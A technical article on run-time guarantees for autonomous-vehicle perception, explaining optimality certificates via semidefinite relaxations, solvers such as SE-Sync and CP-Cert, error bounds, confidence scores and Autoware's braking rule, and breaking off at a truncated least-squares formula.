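# Run-time guarantees for machine perception in autonomous vehicles: optimality certificates, error bounds and their limits

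## What perception software computes, and what a run-time guarantee could say about it

Perception software in an autonomous vehicle uses sensor data to estimate where the vehicle is, which objects surround it, how far away they are and how fast they move. The planning and braking software acts on these estimates without access to the true values, called the ground truth, so a wrong distance can lead directly to a wrong manoeuvre. A run-time guarantee is a statement about the quality of an estimate. Software computes it while the vehicle drives, for the current sensor data. Work on such guarantees comes from optimisation, statistics and formal verification, and the results bound quite different quantities. Most perception software now contains neural networks, which are functions with very many parameters that engineers fit to labelled examples. This fitting does not limit the error on a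 new image.

### From a camera image to the brakes

MIT's *Making self-driving cars safer through keener robot perception*, a profile of the roboticist Heng Yang, describes one way for a vehicle to process a photo of the car it is following. A neural network marks keypoints on the car, such as its mirrors, wheels and doors. The software pairs each keypoint with a point on a 3D car model, then solves an optimisation problem to find the rotation and shift that line up the model's points with the keypoints. The solution gives the car's pose, meaning its position and orientation, and the software can work out the distance from the pose.

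Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, call the two halves of such a pipeline the front end and the back end. The front end extracts features from raw data and matches them, and the back end computes the geometric estimate from the matches. Here the network is in the front end and the optimisation problem is in the back end. Front-end mistakes, such as labelling a mirror as a door handle, reach the back end as outliers, which are measurements unrelated to the quantity it estimates. Vehicles that estimate their own position from camera images use the same division. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a front end that turns images into geometric constraints and a back end that optimises over camera poses.

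In its plainest form, the back end's problem for the car ahead is

minimise over R and t: Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

where pᵢ is a keypoint in the image, Xᵢ the matching point on the 3D model, R a rotation, t a shift, and π the projection of a 3D point into the image. The sum is the cost. A low cost means that the model, placed at that pose, would look much like the car in the photograph.

Suppose the answer is 24 m. Autoware, an open-source software stack for driving, offers a concrete rule for what happens next. According to Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, the module sends an emergency stop signal when the obstacle is closer than

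d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + m

for a vehicle at speed v behind a car moving away at speed u. The response time t is 1 s by default, the decelerations a and b are both 3 m/s², and the margin m is 2 m. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the two braking terms cancel and d is 22 m. An estimate of 24 m therefore produces no emergency stop, and an estimate of 21 m does. Speed matters even more than distance here. If the car ahead does only 18 m/s, d rises to 34.7 m, so an error of 2 m/s in one speed estimate moves the threshold by almost 13 m. (The module considers only obstacles on the vehicle's predicted path, which by default reaches at most 1.5 s ahead, or 30 m at this speed.)

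Some pipelines have no geometric back end. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes one that starts with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. In the default configuration of version 2.0.0, that cloud goes to a neural network called CenterPoint. The network finds the centres of objects and computes their size, orientation and velocity directly, as *Center Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2021) explains. A tracker then links detections across frames, a prediction module extends each object's path along the lanes of the map, and the planner receives the result. The braking module can use these predicted objects or bypass the network by taking obstacle points from the lidar cloud.

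This chain still includes an optimisation problem, but it concerns which object each detection belongs to. Autoware's documentation for an older release of the tracker describes this step as a min-cost flow problem, where the goal is to find the set of pairings between new detections and existing tracks that has the best total score. The solver, muSSP, comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who proved that it returns the exact optimum. An optimal set of pairings can match a detection to the right track even when the detected position is three metres off.

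### Three claims about 24 metres

An optimality statement concerns only the cost. It is the claim that f(x̂, D) ≤ f(x, D) for every possible pose x, where f(x, D) is the cost of x given the data D, and x̂ is the pose that the back end returned. This means that no other placement of the model fits these keypoints better. A program may be able to prove the claim because every term in it is available to the software while the vehicle drives.

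An error bound limits how far an estimate can be from the true value. If the estimated distance is 24 m and the true distance is d*, the bound might be |24 − d*| ≤ 1. The car is then at least 23 m away, so the decision not to brake was right. But the software has no access to d*, so an error bound always depends on some assumption about how the data relate to the true distance.

A probabilistic bound weakens the claim to P(|d̂ − d*| ≤ 1) ≥ 0.95, where d̂ is the distance the software reports. The probability is taken over a population of frames, usually those that resemble a labelled calibration set, as in conformal prediction, so it does not establish whether the error is within the bound for the current frame.

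With a single camera, an optimal estimate can easily be wrong. A camera projects a point at (X, Y, Z) to an image position proportional to X/Z and Y/Z, so a car that is smaller and nearer by the same factor gives the same image. Suppose the real car is eight ninths the size of the model in every dimension. The best fit still puts the car at 24 m and can match the image exactly, and a proof of its optimality would be valid, but the car is 21.3 m away, inside the braking threshold. Yang's group also lets the model change shape by blending vehicles from a library, but this does not remove the ambiguity if the library can form both a large and a small car of the same proportions.

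With an extra assumption, the engineer can bound the error in the distance. If the engineer knows that the model's size is right to within 4 percent, and the keypoints are exact, then the distance is also right to within 4 percent, a little under 1 m. The optimisation does not provide this knowledge of the model's size, so it has to come from another source.

The same gap appears in real data. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) aligned pairs of 3D scans from the public 3DMatch dataset and certified the results. The certificate filtered out many wrong alignments, but some certified alignments were still wrong by about 90° or 180°, because the scenes were symmetric and a rotated scan fitted at least as well as a correctly aligned one. Conditions on the data that exclude such cases are called estimation contracts.

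Probabilistic bounds have a different weakness, which is that the chance of a miss recurs with every frame. The braking module runs ten times a second, so with a coverage of exactly 95 percent, one frame in twenty falls outside the bound, or one every two seconds on average. Successive frames look alike, so the misses may well come in long runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that perception error often varies with the state of the system, and that loose bounds compound when a safety analysis carries them forward in time. A single margin wide enough for the hardest situations may be useless for driving in the easy ones.

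The term "certifiably correct" can mislead readers, because it refers to an estimate that is certified as optimal, which may not be close to the truth. In the MIT profile, Yang describes algorithms that can tell whether estimates "are correct". *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* (2024) defines correctness as global optimality, and *Certifiably Correct Range-Aided SLAM* (2023) likewise notes that certification in robot perception typically means a certificate of optimality.

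### Checking a system while it runs

Run-time verification checks a running system against a stated property. A monitor, a program separate from the function it checks, reads data from the execution and reports whether the property holds. In a simple example from the older release of Autoware, the tracker's diagnostics issue a warning when the delay reaches 0.5 s and an error when it reaches 1 s. The property is precise, and the monitor can observe all the data it needs.

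Testing, by contrast, takes place before deployment and samples a limited number of runs. Engineers can label the test data and compare estimates with ground truth, but the results don't establish what happens in scenes that weren't tested. Proof before deployment covers every case that a mathematical model allows. An engineer could prove that the braking rule prevents a rear-end collision at any pair of speeds, provided that the distance and speeds are correct, the vehicle responds within a second, and both cars brake as the formula assumes. The braking assumption needs checking, because in Autoware the deceleration in the formula is not necessarily the one the vehicle uses in an emergency stop. The distance assumption is harder to prove in advance, because there is no complete model of the images a road can produce.

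A run-time monitor needs no such model, since it only has to judge the current frame. However, it cannot observe the property that matters most. Checking that "the distance is right to within 1 m" would require the unknown true distance d*, so the monitor must check a substitute, such as whether the estimate agrees with another sensor. Even the substitute can be hard to specify when the data are a network's internal values. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

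The verdict must also arrive in time. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says a monitor should trigger an intervention before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. The fast version of TEASER could find an alignment in milliseconds, but certifying the answer took 1.12 s even for problems with fewer than 50 pairwise measurements. At 20 m/s a vehicle travels 22 m in that time, which equals the braking distance computed above.

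### Soundness, completeness and the option to fail

A checker is sound if it never certifies a wrong answer, and complete if it certifies every right one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In a vehicle, an unsound checker leads to silent failures, in which nothing flags a wrong output. An incomplete checker leads to false alarms, which can make the car brake hard for no reason and endanger the traffic behind it.

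Both words depend on what "wrong" means. A checker that certifies the pose at 24 m as optimal is sound, because no pose has a lower cost. If the same certificate were taken to mean that the distance is correct to within 1 m, the checker would be unsound, even though the frame and the output are the same.

The appendix of the TEASER paper gives the definition that much of this literature builds on. An algorithm for an optimisation problem with input data D is certifiable if, after solving the problem, it either supplies a certificate for the quality of its solution or declares failure. The certificate may be a proof of optimality, a finite bound on the suboptimality gap (the cost of the returned solution minus a proven lower bound on the best cost), or a finite bound on the distance between the estimate and the optimal solution. None of these certificates limits how far the estimate is from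 the ground truth. Yang and colleagues note that if the data are random and unrelated to the unknown, solving the problem to optimality does not bring the estimate closer to the unknown's true value.

Certifiable algorithms are described as sound but not necessarily complete. They can declare failure because estimation with outliers has worst cases in which no fast algorithm can get near the optimum. The common alternative is a fast heuristic such as RANSAC, which fits the pose to small random samples of the matches and keeps the candidate that most matches support. A vehicle can act on a declared failure, but *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2020) points out that such heuristics can fail without notice.

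The definition, read literally, allows an algorithm that always declares failure. A year later, Yang and Carlone closed this gap by requiring the algorithm to run in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) and to reach the certified optimum on common inputs. On the worst inputs, it must still return a measure of suboptimality. Which inputs count as common may be an empirical question, so whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on the data its designers tried. Recent work follows this pattern. *A Certifiably Correct Algorithm for Generalized Robot-World and Hand-Eye Calibration* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates the placement of sensors on robots and returns a suboptimality bound along with its estimates.

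The definition was part of a broader goal. *Certifiable Perception for Robots and Autonomous Vehicles* (Carlone, 2019) includes, under "certifiable performance", the question of whether a perception system could fail less often than an expert human. Answering it requires knowing how often the system's estimates are wrong, which an optimality certificate cannot establish without further assumptions.

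### Why a confidence score is not a bound

Detection networks attach a score to each output, usually between 0 and 1, which software uses to decide which detections to keep. Autoware keeps CenterPoint detections that score at least 0.35, while the cut-off for BEVDet, a network that works from camera images, is 0.2. A high score does not bound the position error in metres, so a car detected at 21 m with a score of 0.95 could actually be 24 m away.

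A score between 0 and 1 is a probability only if it matches how often detections with that score are right on the roads where the vehicle drives. About 95 percent of detections with a score of 0.95, for example, would have to be right. The network's arithmetic does not ensure this. Squaring every score and lowering the cut-off from 0.35 to 0.1225 would keep the same detections in the same order, but would change every score strictly between 0 and 1. The filter works equally well with either set of scores, so its success is not evidence that either set gives true probabilities.

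The score also comes from the same network and the same input as the estimate, so a pattern in the image that causes a wrong position may also cause a high score. If the network misses a car altogether, there is no detection to score.

Autoware's tracker has settings for each detector that determine whether it relies on the detector's reported existence probability, size, class and orientation. Engineers choose these settings beforehand, and they do not change with the difficulty of a particular frame. Autoware's *Perception component design* aims to provide a platform on which users could pursue "error-free recognition", but lists achieving it as a non-goal. Scores can still be used to build a guarantee once labelled data show how large the corresponding errors are.

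| Kind of evidence | What it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality certificate | Cost of the solution above the lowest possible cost | That the cost function is the right one to minimise |
| Estimation contract | Distance between an optimal estimate and the ground truth | Enough good measurements, with limited noise, to fix a single answer |
| Check against sensor data and a known shape | Mismatch between the estimate and the measured points | A correct shape model and a sufficient view of the object |
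| Bound computed from the network | Change in the output over a stated range of inputs | That the real input lies in that range |
| Conformal prediction | Probability that a set of values misses the truth | That new data resemble the calibration data |
| Perception contract | Perception error under which the whole vehicle remains safe | A correct model of the vehicle, and perception that meets the bound |
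| Experiments with monitors | No single error; they measure missed failures and false alarms | That failures in use resemble those in the experiment |
| Records from public roads | No single error; they document failures that occurred | Complete reporting and a correct account of the cause |

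## Proofs of optimality for estimators that solve an optimisation problem

An optimality certificate must rule out every other pose, but software cannot compare infinitely many poses one at a time. Instead, it enlarges the set of allowed answers until the problem becomes easy to solve. The enlarged set still contains every original answer, so its lowest cost cannot be higher than that of the original problem. If the vehicle's estimate achieves this cost, no pose fits the data better. Most robotics papers use a construction that Naum Shor published in 1987.

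### From a hard problem to a lower bound

The method applies to problems of the form

minimise x′Cx subject to x′Aᵢx = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

where x is a list of n unknown numbers, x′ is its transpose, the symmetric matrix C holds the measurements, and each matrix Aᵢ with its number bᵢ expresses one constraint. Rotations fit this form. A square matrix R is a rotation or a reflection when R′R = I, and every entry of that equation is quadratic in R. Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot (2026), in *Following a Unique Path*, point out that any problem with polynomial cost and constraints fits too, since extra variables can stand for the higher powers.

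Many real costs are not polynomial, so engineers have to change them before they can certify a solution. For example, projecting a car's keypoints into an image involves dividing by depth. Measuring how far each model point lies from the camera ray through its keypoint gives a quadratic cost instead. *A QCQP-Representable IMU Pre-Integration Factor for Certifiable State Estimation* (Rai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change for inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning rate. The usual formula for converting turning rates into a rotation contains sines and cosines, so the paper replaces it with a ratio of polynomials that nearly agrees with it for small turns. A certificate then applies to the new cost, so the answer may not be optimal for the original one.

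The constraints make the problem hard. A local solver starts from an initial guess and adjusts it until no small change lowers the objective function. On a curved set such as the rotations, it can stop far from the best answer. Rai and colleagues show a case where a badly initialised local solver combined satellite positions with inertial data. The estimated path was fairly close to the true one, but the estimated orientation was upside down.

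To relax the problem, write X = xx′, the n × n matrix whose entries are the products xᵢxⱼ. Then x′Cx = tr(CX), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so the cost and the constraints become linear in X. A symmetric matrix has the form xx′ exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be positive semidefinite, which means that v′Xv ≥ 0 for every vector v (written X ⪰ 0), and its rank must be at most one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Only the rank condition is difficult. Dropping it leaves

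minimise tr(CX) subject to tr(AᵢX) = bᵢ and X ⪰ 0

This is a semidefinite program, known in this setting as Shor's relaxation. It is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the cost of every allowed x, and the relaxation is tight when that bound equals the lowest of those costs.

A certifier can often use the bound without solving the relaxation. Choose any numbers λ₁, …, λₘ, the multipliers, and form the certificate matrix

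H = C + λ₁A₁ + … + λₘAₘ

For every allowed x, the constraints give x′Hx = x′Cx + Σλᵢbᵢ. If H is positive semidefinite, the left side is never negative, so no allowed x can have an objective value below −Σλᵢbᵢ. This proves that the candidate x̂ is optimal if its objective value equals the bound, which happens when x̂′Hx̂ = 0. Because H is positive semidefinite, this condition is equivalent to Hx̂ = 0.

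The procedure therefore has three steps: solve the linear equations Hx̂ = 0 for the multipliers, build H, and test whether it is positive semidefinite. For the last step, *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* recommends a Cholesky factorisation, a standard matrix routine that fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Any other program can repeat the test from the multipliers alone, without relying on the solver that found x̂.

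### Three headings that face forward or backward

Suppose that three parked cars each face forward (xᵢ = 1) or backward (xᵢ = −1) along a street. The software has strong evidence that cars 1 and 2 face the same way and that cars 2 and 3 do, and weaker evidence that cars 1 and 3 face opposite ways. One cost that expresses this is

f = −3x₁x₂ − 3x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, with x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = 1

Three cars allow only eight combinations, which a program could simply try. A hundred cars would allow about 10³⁰.

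The candidate (1, 1, 1) costs −5. Each product in f contributes half its coefficient to two entries of C, so the equations Hx̂ = 0 are

λ₁ − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0
−1.5 + λ₂ − 1.5 = 0
0.5 − 1.5 + λ₃ = 0

The multipliers are (1, 3, 1), and the certificate matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.5 and 4.5. None is negative, so the candidate is optimal. The same proof also fits on one line:

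f + 5 = ¼(x₁ − x₃)² + ¾(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)²

Squares cannot be negative, so f is at least −5 for every combination. The candidate (−1, −1, −1) also gives f = −5, because the data contain only comparisons between the cars. A certificate proves that no answer is better, but it does not rule out another that is equally good.

The point (1, 1, −1) has an objective value of −1. The equations give the multipliers (2, 0, −1), and the third diagonal entry of H is −1. A positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative diagonal entry, so the test correctly fails.

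The test can also fail for an optimal answer. Let f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, so that every pair of cars seems to face opposite ways. Three cars cannot do this, and the minimum, f = −1, has one car facing the opposite way to the other two. For (1, 1, −1) the multipliers are (0, 0, 1), and H has an eigenvalue of −0.5, so the test fails. The relaxation is not tight. It allows a matrix X with ones on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, as if the headings were three arrows in a plane at 120° to each other, which gives an objective value of −1.5. The multipliers (½, ½, ½) prove that the relaxation can go no lower. The software therefore has an optimal answer with a suboptimality gap of 0.5, which does not rule out a better answer.

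### Solving locally and certifying afterwards

Solving the relaxation directly would give both the answer and its certificate, but X is too large in many real problems. City10000, a standard test problem, has 10,000 vehicle poses in a plane, each with a rotation (two rows of unknowns) and a position (one row). X therefore has 30,000 rows and 900 million entries, which take 7.2 GB just to store in double precision. Fast local solvers often find the optimum of such problems in practice, so many certifiable systems use one to get a candidate answer and then compute only the multipliers and H.

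City10000 is a pose graph, a model that vehicles use to locate themselves while they build a map. Its nodes are the vehicle's poses at different times, and its edges are measured motions between pairs of poses. Some edges link successive poses, and others link two moments when the vehicle recognised the same place. The cost is

Σ κᵢⱼ‖Rⱼ − RᵢR̃ᵢⱼ‖² + τᵢⱼ‖tⱼ − tᵢ − Rᵢt̃ᵢⱼ‖²

where Rᵢ and tᵢ are the rotation and position at node i, the tildes mark measurements, and the weights κ and τ are larger for more precise ones. If the vehicle could only face forward or backward, each rotation would be a sign and the first term would reduce to a constant plus a multiple of xᵢxⱼ. The three-car problem is therefore the rotation part of a tiny pose graph with one loop.

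*Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Rosen, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of bad local minima in such a problem. Local searches on data from a robot driven through a multilevel parking garage ended in trajectories too distorted to use as a map. No efficient algorithm can find the optimum for every pose graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, but vehicles may not meet the worst cases. Carlone's group observed that a semidefinite relaxation of the pose-graph problem was frequently tight, so they could certify a good candidate once a local search had found it. Rosen's group then proved that, for small enough noise, the relaxation has a unique solution that gives the exact optimum. Their algorithm SE-Sync finds this solution for problems of practical size, and Rosen and colleagues describe it as the first practical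 method of this kind for mapping.

SE-Sync avoids the huge matrix by writing X = YY′, a factorisation that Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed, where Y has as many rows as X but only p columns. X is then automatically positive semidefinite, and with p = 4 the City10000 problem has 120,000 unknowns instead of 900 million entries. The *Overview* reports that such solvers can handle matrices with tens of thousands of rows in seconds on a laptop, while generic semidefinite solvers can struggle with hundreds. However, the problem in Y is no longer convex, so its solution needs a certificate too. The test is the same as before, with HY = 0 in place of Hx̂ = 0.

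A failed test also gives a direction in which to improve the candidate. In the three-car problem, Y with one column is a list of signs, and a second column turns each sign into an arrow in the plane. Rotating the third arrow of the bad candidate (1, 1, −1) to an angle θ from the other two changes the cost to −3 − 2cos θ, which falls steadily from −1 at θ = 180° to −5 at θ = 0. With one column, the third sign could only jump from −1 to 1. The certificate matrix gave the direction for this change, because its negative entry belonged to the third car. The Riemannian Staircase repeats this process, adding a column whenever H has a negative eigenvalue.

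Until recently, each new combination of sensors needed its own solver of this type. *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (Xu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that work. A factor graph is a diagram that connects each measurement to the few unknowns it depends on, and robotics libraries such as GTSAM turn these diagrams into local solvers. Xu and colleagues proved that the Burer-Monteiro version of a problem has a factor graph with the same connections, so an engineer only has to replace each variable and measurement with a higher-dimensional counterpart. Since every constraint involves a single variable, a computer can find the multipliers by solving many small least-squares problems in parallel. The developers estimate that building a certifiable estimator now takes hours instead of months.

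They compared the method with GTSAM's ordinary local solver on 12 pose graphs, using one core of a desktop Intel i9. Both methods started from the path given by adding up the measured motions. The local solver found the optimum in eight of the 12 cases. Four results show the range:

| Pose graph | Poses | Cost, local solver | Cost, certified | Time, local solver | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
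| City10000 | 10,000 | 638.6 | 638.6 | 0.49 s | 0.56 s |
| MIT | 808 | 1,298 | 61.15 | 0.12 s | 0.47 s |
| Torus | 5,000 | 52,760 | 24,230 | 3.93 s | 23.55 s |
| Rim | 10,093 | 15,100 | 5,461 | 6.46 s | 81.48 s |

When the local solution was already optimal, as in City10000, proving it took very little extra time. On the MIT data, the local solver stopped at a solution whose objective value was 21 times the minimum, and a system without an optimality check would not have detected this. Xu and colleagues describe the extra time in such cases as a small constant multiple of one local optimisation, but on the Rim data the multiple is almost 13. All of these runs processed a complete recording at once, whereas a moving vehicle has to update its estimate as data arrive.

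### When the multipliers are not unique

If a relaxation is loose, engineers can often tighten it by adding redundant constraints. These are equations that every feasible solution of the original problem already satisfies, so they rule out none of those solutions, but they do exclude some of the extra matrices that the relaxation allows.

The three cars can show how this works if the weight of the contradictory evidence is raised from 1 to 2, so that f = −3x₁x₂ − 3x₂x₃ + 2x₁x₃. The best answer is still (1, 1, 1), now at −4, but the relaxation gives −4.25. Treating the products a = x₁x₂, b = x₂x₃ and c = x₁x₃ as unknowns turns the cost into −3a − 3b + 2c. The new list of unknowns is (1, a, b, c), where the leading 1 counts as a variable so that every term is quadratic. All four squares equal 1, and ab = c. With these five constraints the relaxation still gives −4.25. For actual headings, bc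 = a and ac = b follow from those five, but adding them raises the relaxation's value to exactly −4.

There are now seven multipliers, but Hx̂ = 0 supplies only four equations, so infinitely many sets of multipliers satisfy them. One solution sets the multipliers of the three product constraints to zero, which makes a diagonal entry of H equal to −1, so the test fails. Another solution uses 1 for each square and (1, −1.5, −1.5) for the products. Its matrix has eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which proves that −4 is optimal. Solving the linear equations does not favour the second solution over the first, and searching all the solutions for a positive semidefinite H is itself a semidefinite program, which removes the fast procedure's advantage.

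Holmes and colleagues published a way around this in September 2026, an algorithm called CP-Cert. It uses an idea from interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs. These methods add a penalty to the cost and minimise

tr(CX) − μ log det X

under the same linear constraints. The penalty grows without limit as X approaches a matrix that has no inverse, so the minimiser X(μ) always has one. At the minimum, HX = μI, and therefore H = μX⁻¹. The certificate matrix is now unique. As μ shrinks towards zero, the matrices X(μ) trace a curve, the central path, which ends at a solution of the relaxation.

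An ordinary interior-point solver starts far from this end point, but CP-Cert already has a candidate x̂, so it starts nearby, at x̂x̂′ + δI with δ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. It uses Newton steps to reach the central path, then follows the path back towards the candidate. After each step it builds and tests H, stopping at the first success. It reports failure if X drifts away from x̂x̂′ or if ten steps produce no certificate. Each step requires solving a large linear system for the multipliers. Because X stays close to the candidate, CP-Cert can prepare an approximate solution of that system once and reuse it throughout, which accounts for much of its speed.

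The method assumes that the relaxation is rank-tight, meaning that all its solutions have rank one. This is stricter than ordinary tightness, because if two different answers tie for the lowest objective value, a mixture of their matrices is also a solution, with rank two. Holmes and colleagues check rank-tightness for their applications by experiment but do not prove it.

### CP-Cert on simulated and real data

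The main application is matching two clouds of 3D points when some of the proposed matches are outliers. A rigid motion preserves distances, so the points in two correct matches must be equally far apart in both clouds. The software scores how well each pair of matches agrees and looks for the group with the best total agreement and no conflicting pairs. A local solver called CLIPPER proposes a group, and CP-Cert tries to certify it. Both work on a continuous version of the problem, whose optimum does not always correspond to the best yes-or-no choice of matches.

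Holmes and colleagues built a deliberately difficult case in which the target cloud contains two copies of the source cloud in different poses, one with 150 points and the other with 50. From its default starting point, CLIPPER generally selected the correct group, the one belonging to the larger copy, and CP-Cert certified it. From a bad starting point, CLIPPER selected the smaller copy, and CP-Cert did not certify it. As with TEASER's symmetric scenes, the proof shows only that the larger group has the higher score.

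A larger simulation consisted of 900 trials with 100 matches each, half of them wrong, and varied the scoring scale. In 842 trials the relaxation had a rank-one solution, so the certificates could be checked against the known optimum. CP-Cert never certified a suboptimal answer, but in 0.24 percent of those 842 trials it failed to certify a CLIPPER answer that it should have certified. A version of RANSAC adapted to the same score reached the optimum in only 22 percent of the 842 trials.

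The scoring scale mattered as much as the solver. When it was at least 30 times too large for the noise, the optimal group contained all 100 matches, including the 50 wrong ones. A better solver could not have fixed this, because a wrong answer was optimal under the objective function.

Holmes and colleagues compared the speed of CP-Cert with that of Mosek, a commercial interior-point solver. With 200 matches and close to 20,000 constraints, CP-Cert took about 0.1 s, roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Mosek. Once the matches are fixed, the remaining pose problem has only 13 rows and 21 constraints. CP-Cert certified its solution in about 1 ms, compared with 4 to 7 ms for Mosek.

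The real data came from the stereo camera of a small drone in a machine hall, in a sequence of the public EuRoC dataset that is labelled easy. Neural networks computed the depth of each pixel and matched points between two frames, and 16 to 21 percent of the matches were outliers on average. CP-Cert certified every pose calculation. The matching step was slower and failed more often:

| Time between frames | Average number of matches | Matchings certified | Time if certified | Time if not certified |
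|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 414 | 93.6% | 0.98 s | 4.63 s |
| 0.25 s | 362 | 93.2% | 0.62 s | 4.10 s |
| 0.50 s | 323 | 94.0% | 0.47 s | 2.90 s |
| 1.00 s | 278 | 94.1% | 0.35 s | 2.05 s |

Average position errors ranged from 2.5 mm for the shortest interval to 21 mm for the longest. Holmes and colleagues re-solved some of the uncertified cases with Mosek and found that CLIPPER had stopped at a fairly harmless local optimum. A missing certificate may therefore correctly indicate that a vehicle's estimate is not globally optimal, yet not justify an emergency stop.

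Separate certificates for the matching and the pose do not prove that the combination is optimal for the whole problem. TEASER certifies both steps together, but Holmes and colleagues report that it takes 12 s for about 200 matches.

### Certificates in floating-point arithmetic

Computers round numbers, so an eigenvalue that should be zero may come out slightly negative. Certifiers therefore test H + τI instead of H, where τ is a small tolerance. This weakens the proof because the lower bound can fall by τ times the sum of the squares of the unknowns, so the effect of a tolerance depends on the scale of the problem.

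In CP-Cert's matching problem, the squares of the unknowns add up to 1 by definition. Both of its tolerances are 10⁻⁵, so a certified group's score is at most 0.00002 below the best, while a good group's score is on the order of the number of matches in it. Pose graphs have no such limit on the sum of squares. Xu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 for them. In City10000, the squares of the 10,000 rotations add up to 20,000, which allows an error of up to 20 in a cost of 638.6, and the positions increase the allowed error further. The actual error may be far smaller, but the test does not rule out one that large.

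The paper's results for another kind of map, range-aided mapping, suggest that the problem is real. Here the vehicle measures only its distance to landmarks, and the relaxation is usually a little loose. The software therefore reports both the relaxation's value, as a lower bound, and the cost of the final answer. In one run on the dataset Goats 16, the bound was 4,106 and the cost was 3,894, although a valid lower bound cannot exceed the cost of an actual answer. From a different starting point the same software gave a bound of 3,718, and the specialised solver CORA gave 3,686. The bound exceeds the cost in four of the 16 range-aided runs. The tolerance is probably the cause, because the algorithm reports the cost where it stopped without subtracting the slack. The paper's rule sets the tolerance at about 0.04 for the Goats 16 run.

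A bound above the cost is visibly wrong, but the error in Goats 15 is more worrying because the bound looked plausible. The final cost was 18,200 and one run gave a bound of 17,390, so the answer seemed to be within 5 percent of the optimum. But CORA found a relaxation value of 16,070, and the relaxation has only one minimum, so 17,390 was not a proven bound. The relaxation supports a gap of only about 13 percent. A monitor that checked only whether the gap was below 10 percent would have accepted the answer because of the unproven bound. Although the mathematics of the certificate is sound, an implementation also has to account for its tolerances.

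### Speed on the road

None of these times was measured on a vehicle's computer. Holmes and colleagues used an Intel Xeon server processor, with 20 threads for the comparison with Mosek, and the pose-graph times come from a desktop. On a vehicle, the estimator would also have to share the processor with detection, prediction and planning.

The pose step would probably run in real time even on slower hardware, since its certificate takes only 1 or 2 ms. The matching step is still too slow. In the EuRoC test, where frames were 0.05 s apart, a successful certificate arrived after about 20 further frames on average. Failures took about five to seven times as long as successes, which is bad for safety because warnings about doubtful estimates arrive later than confirmations of good ones. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 93 m during a delay of 4.63 s.

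The vehicle could partly solve this problem with a deadline, treating any estimate not certified within 0.1 s as uncertified. The checker would remain sound, because a timeout never produces a certificate, but it would raise many more false alarms. On the EuRoC data, where frames are 0.05 s apart, such a deadline would probably reject most of the good matchings too.

### How much noise a certificate survives

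Engineers need to know before deployment how often certificates will be missing. For the three cars, we can calculate exactly when this happens. Let w be the weight of the evidence that cars 1 and 3 face opposite ways, so that f = −3x₁x₂ − 3x₂x₃ + wx₁x₃. The eigenvalues of H for the candidate (1, 1, 1) are 0, 4.5 and 1.5 − w, so the certificate exists as long as w is at most 1.5. The candidate stays optimal until w reaches 3. When w is between 1.5 and 3, the local solver can return the best answer, but the basic test will still reject it.

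Real problems have no such simple formula. Rosen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that some proofs guarantee a range of noise within which certification succeeds, but that there seemed to be no general tools for calculating the size of this range sharply. They considered such results especially useful for autonomous vehicles. In the existing theory for pose graphs and rotation averaging, one important factor in the size of the range is the spectral gap of the measurement graph, a number that is larger when many precise measurements tie the poses together. The spectral gap also affects how accurate the estimate can be, so a route with few recognised places is likely to give worse estimates and fewer certificates.

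The newer papers still establish tightness by experiment for the problems they test. In simulated matching trials by Holmes and colleagues, the relaxation was rank-tight in every trial where the scoring scale was at least 0.6 times the value suited to the noise, and in more than 70 percent of trials where it was smaller. Rai and colleagues note that few relaxations in robotics are tight by construction. An engineer can therefore use recorded drives to estimate how often a certificate will be missing, with the same limits as any other test before deployment.

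## Certificates when much of the input is wrong, and when an optimal answer is a true one

Most of the relaxations described so far are tight when measurements are noisy but not plainly wrong, and Yang and Carlone point out that real data seldom meet this condition. To match two lidar scans, for example, a program compares descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the surface around each point. Points on two fence posts or two stretches of flat wall have almost the same descriptors, so the program often pairs points that do not correspond. According to Yang and colleagues, matching is less accurate in 3D than in images, and it is considered common for 95 percent of matches to be outliers, or wrong matches. They used a hand-designed descriptor, FPFH, to locate objects such as a cereal box in eight indoor scenes. There were 525 matches per scene on average, and their algorithm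 accepted only 6.5 percent of them. A neural network can learn a better descriptor, but that descriptor still summarises a small neighbourhood, and many neighbourhoods look alike.

### A cost with a ceiling

In ordinary least squares, each measurement adds the square of its error to the cost. If good matches are off by 5 cm, one match that is off by 2 m counts as much as 1,600 of them, and the solver will shift the whole estimate to reduce that one error. Truncated least squares puts a ceiling on each term:

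minimise over x: Σᵢ min(‖yᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖², c²)

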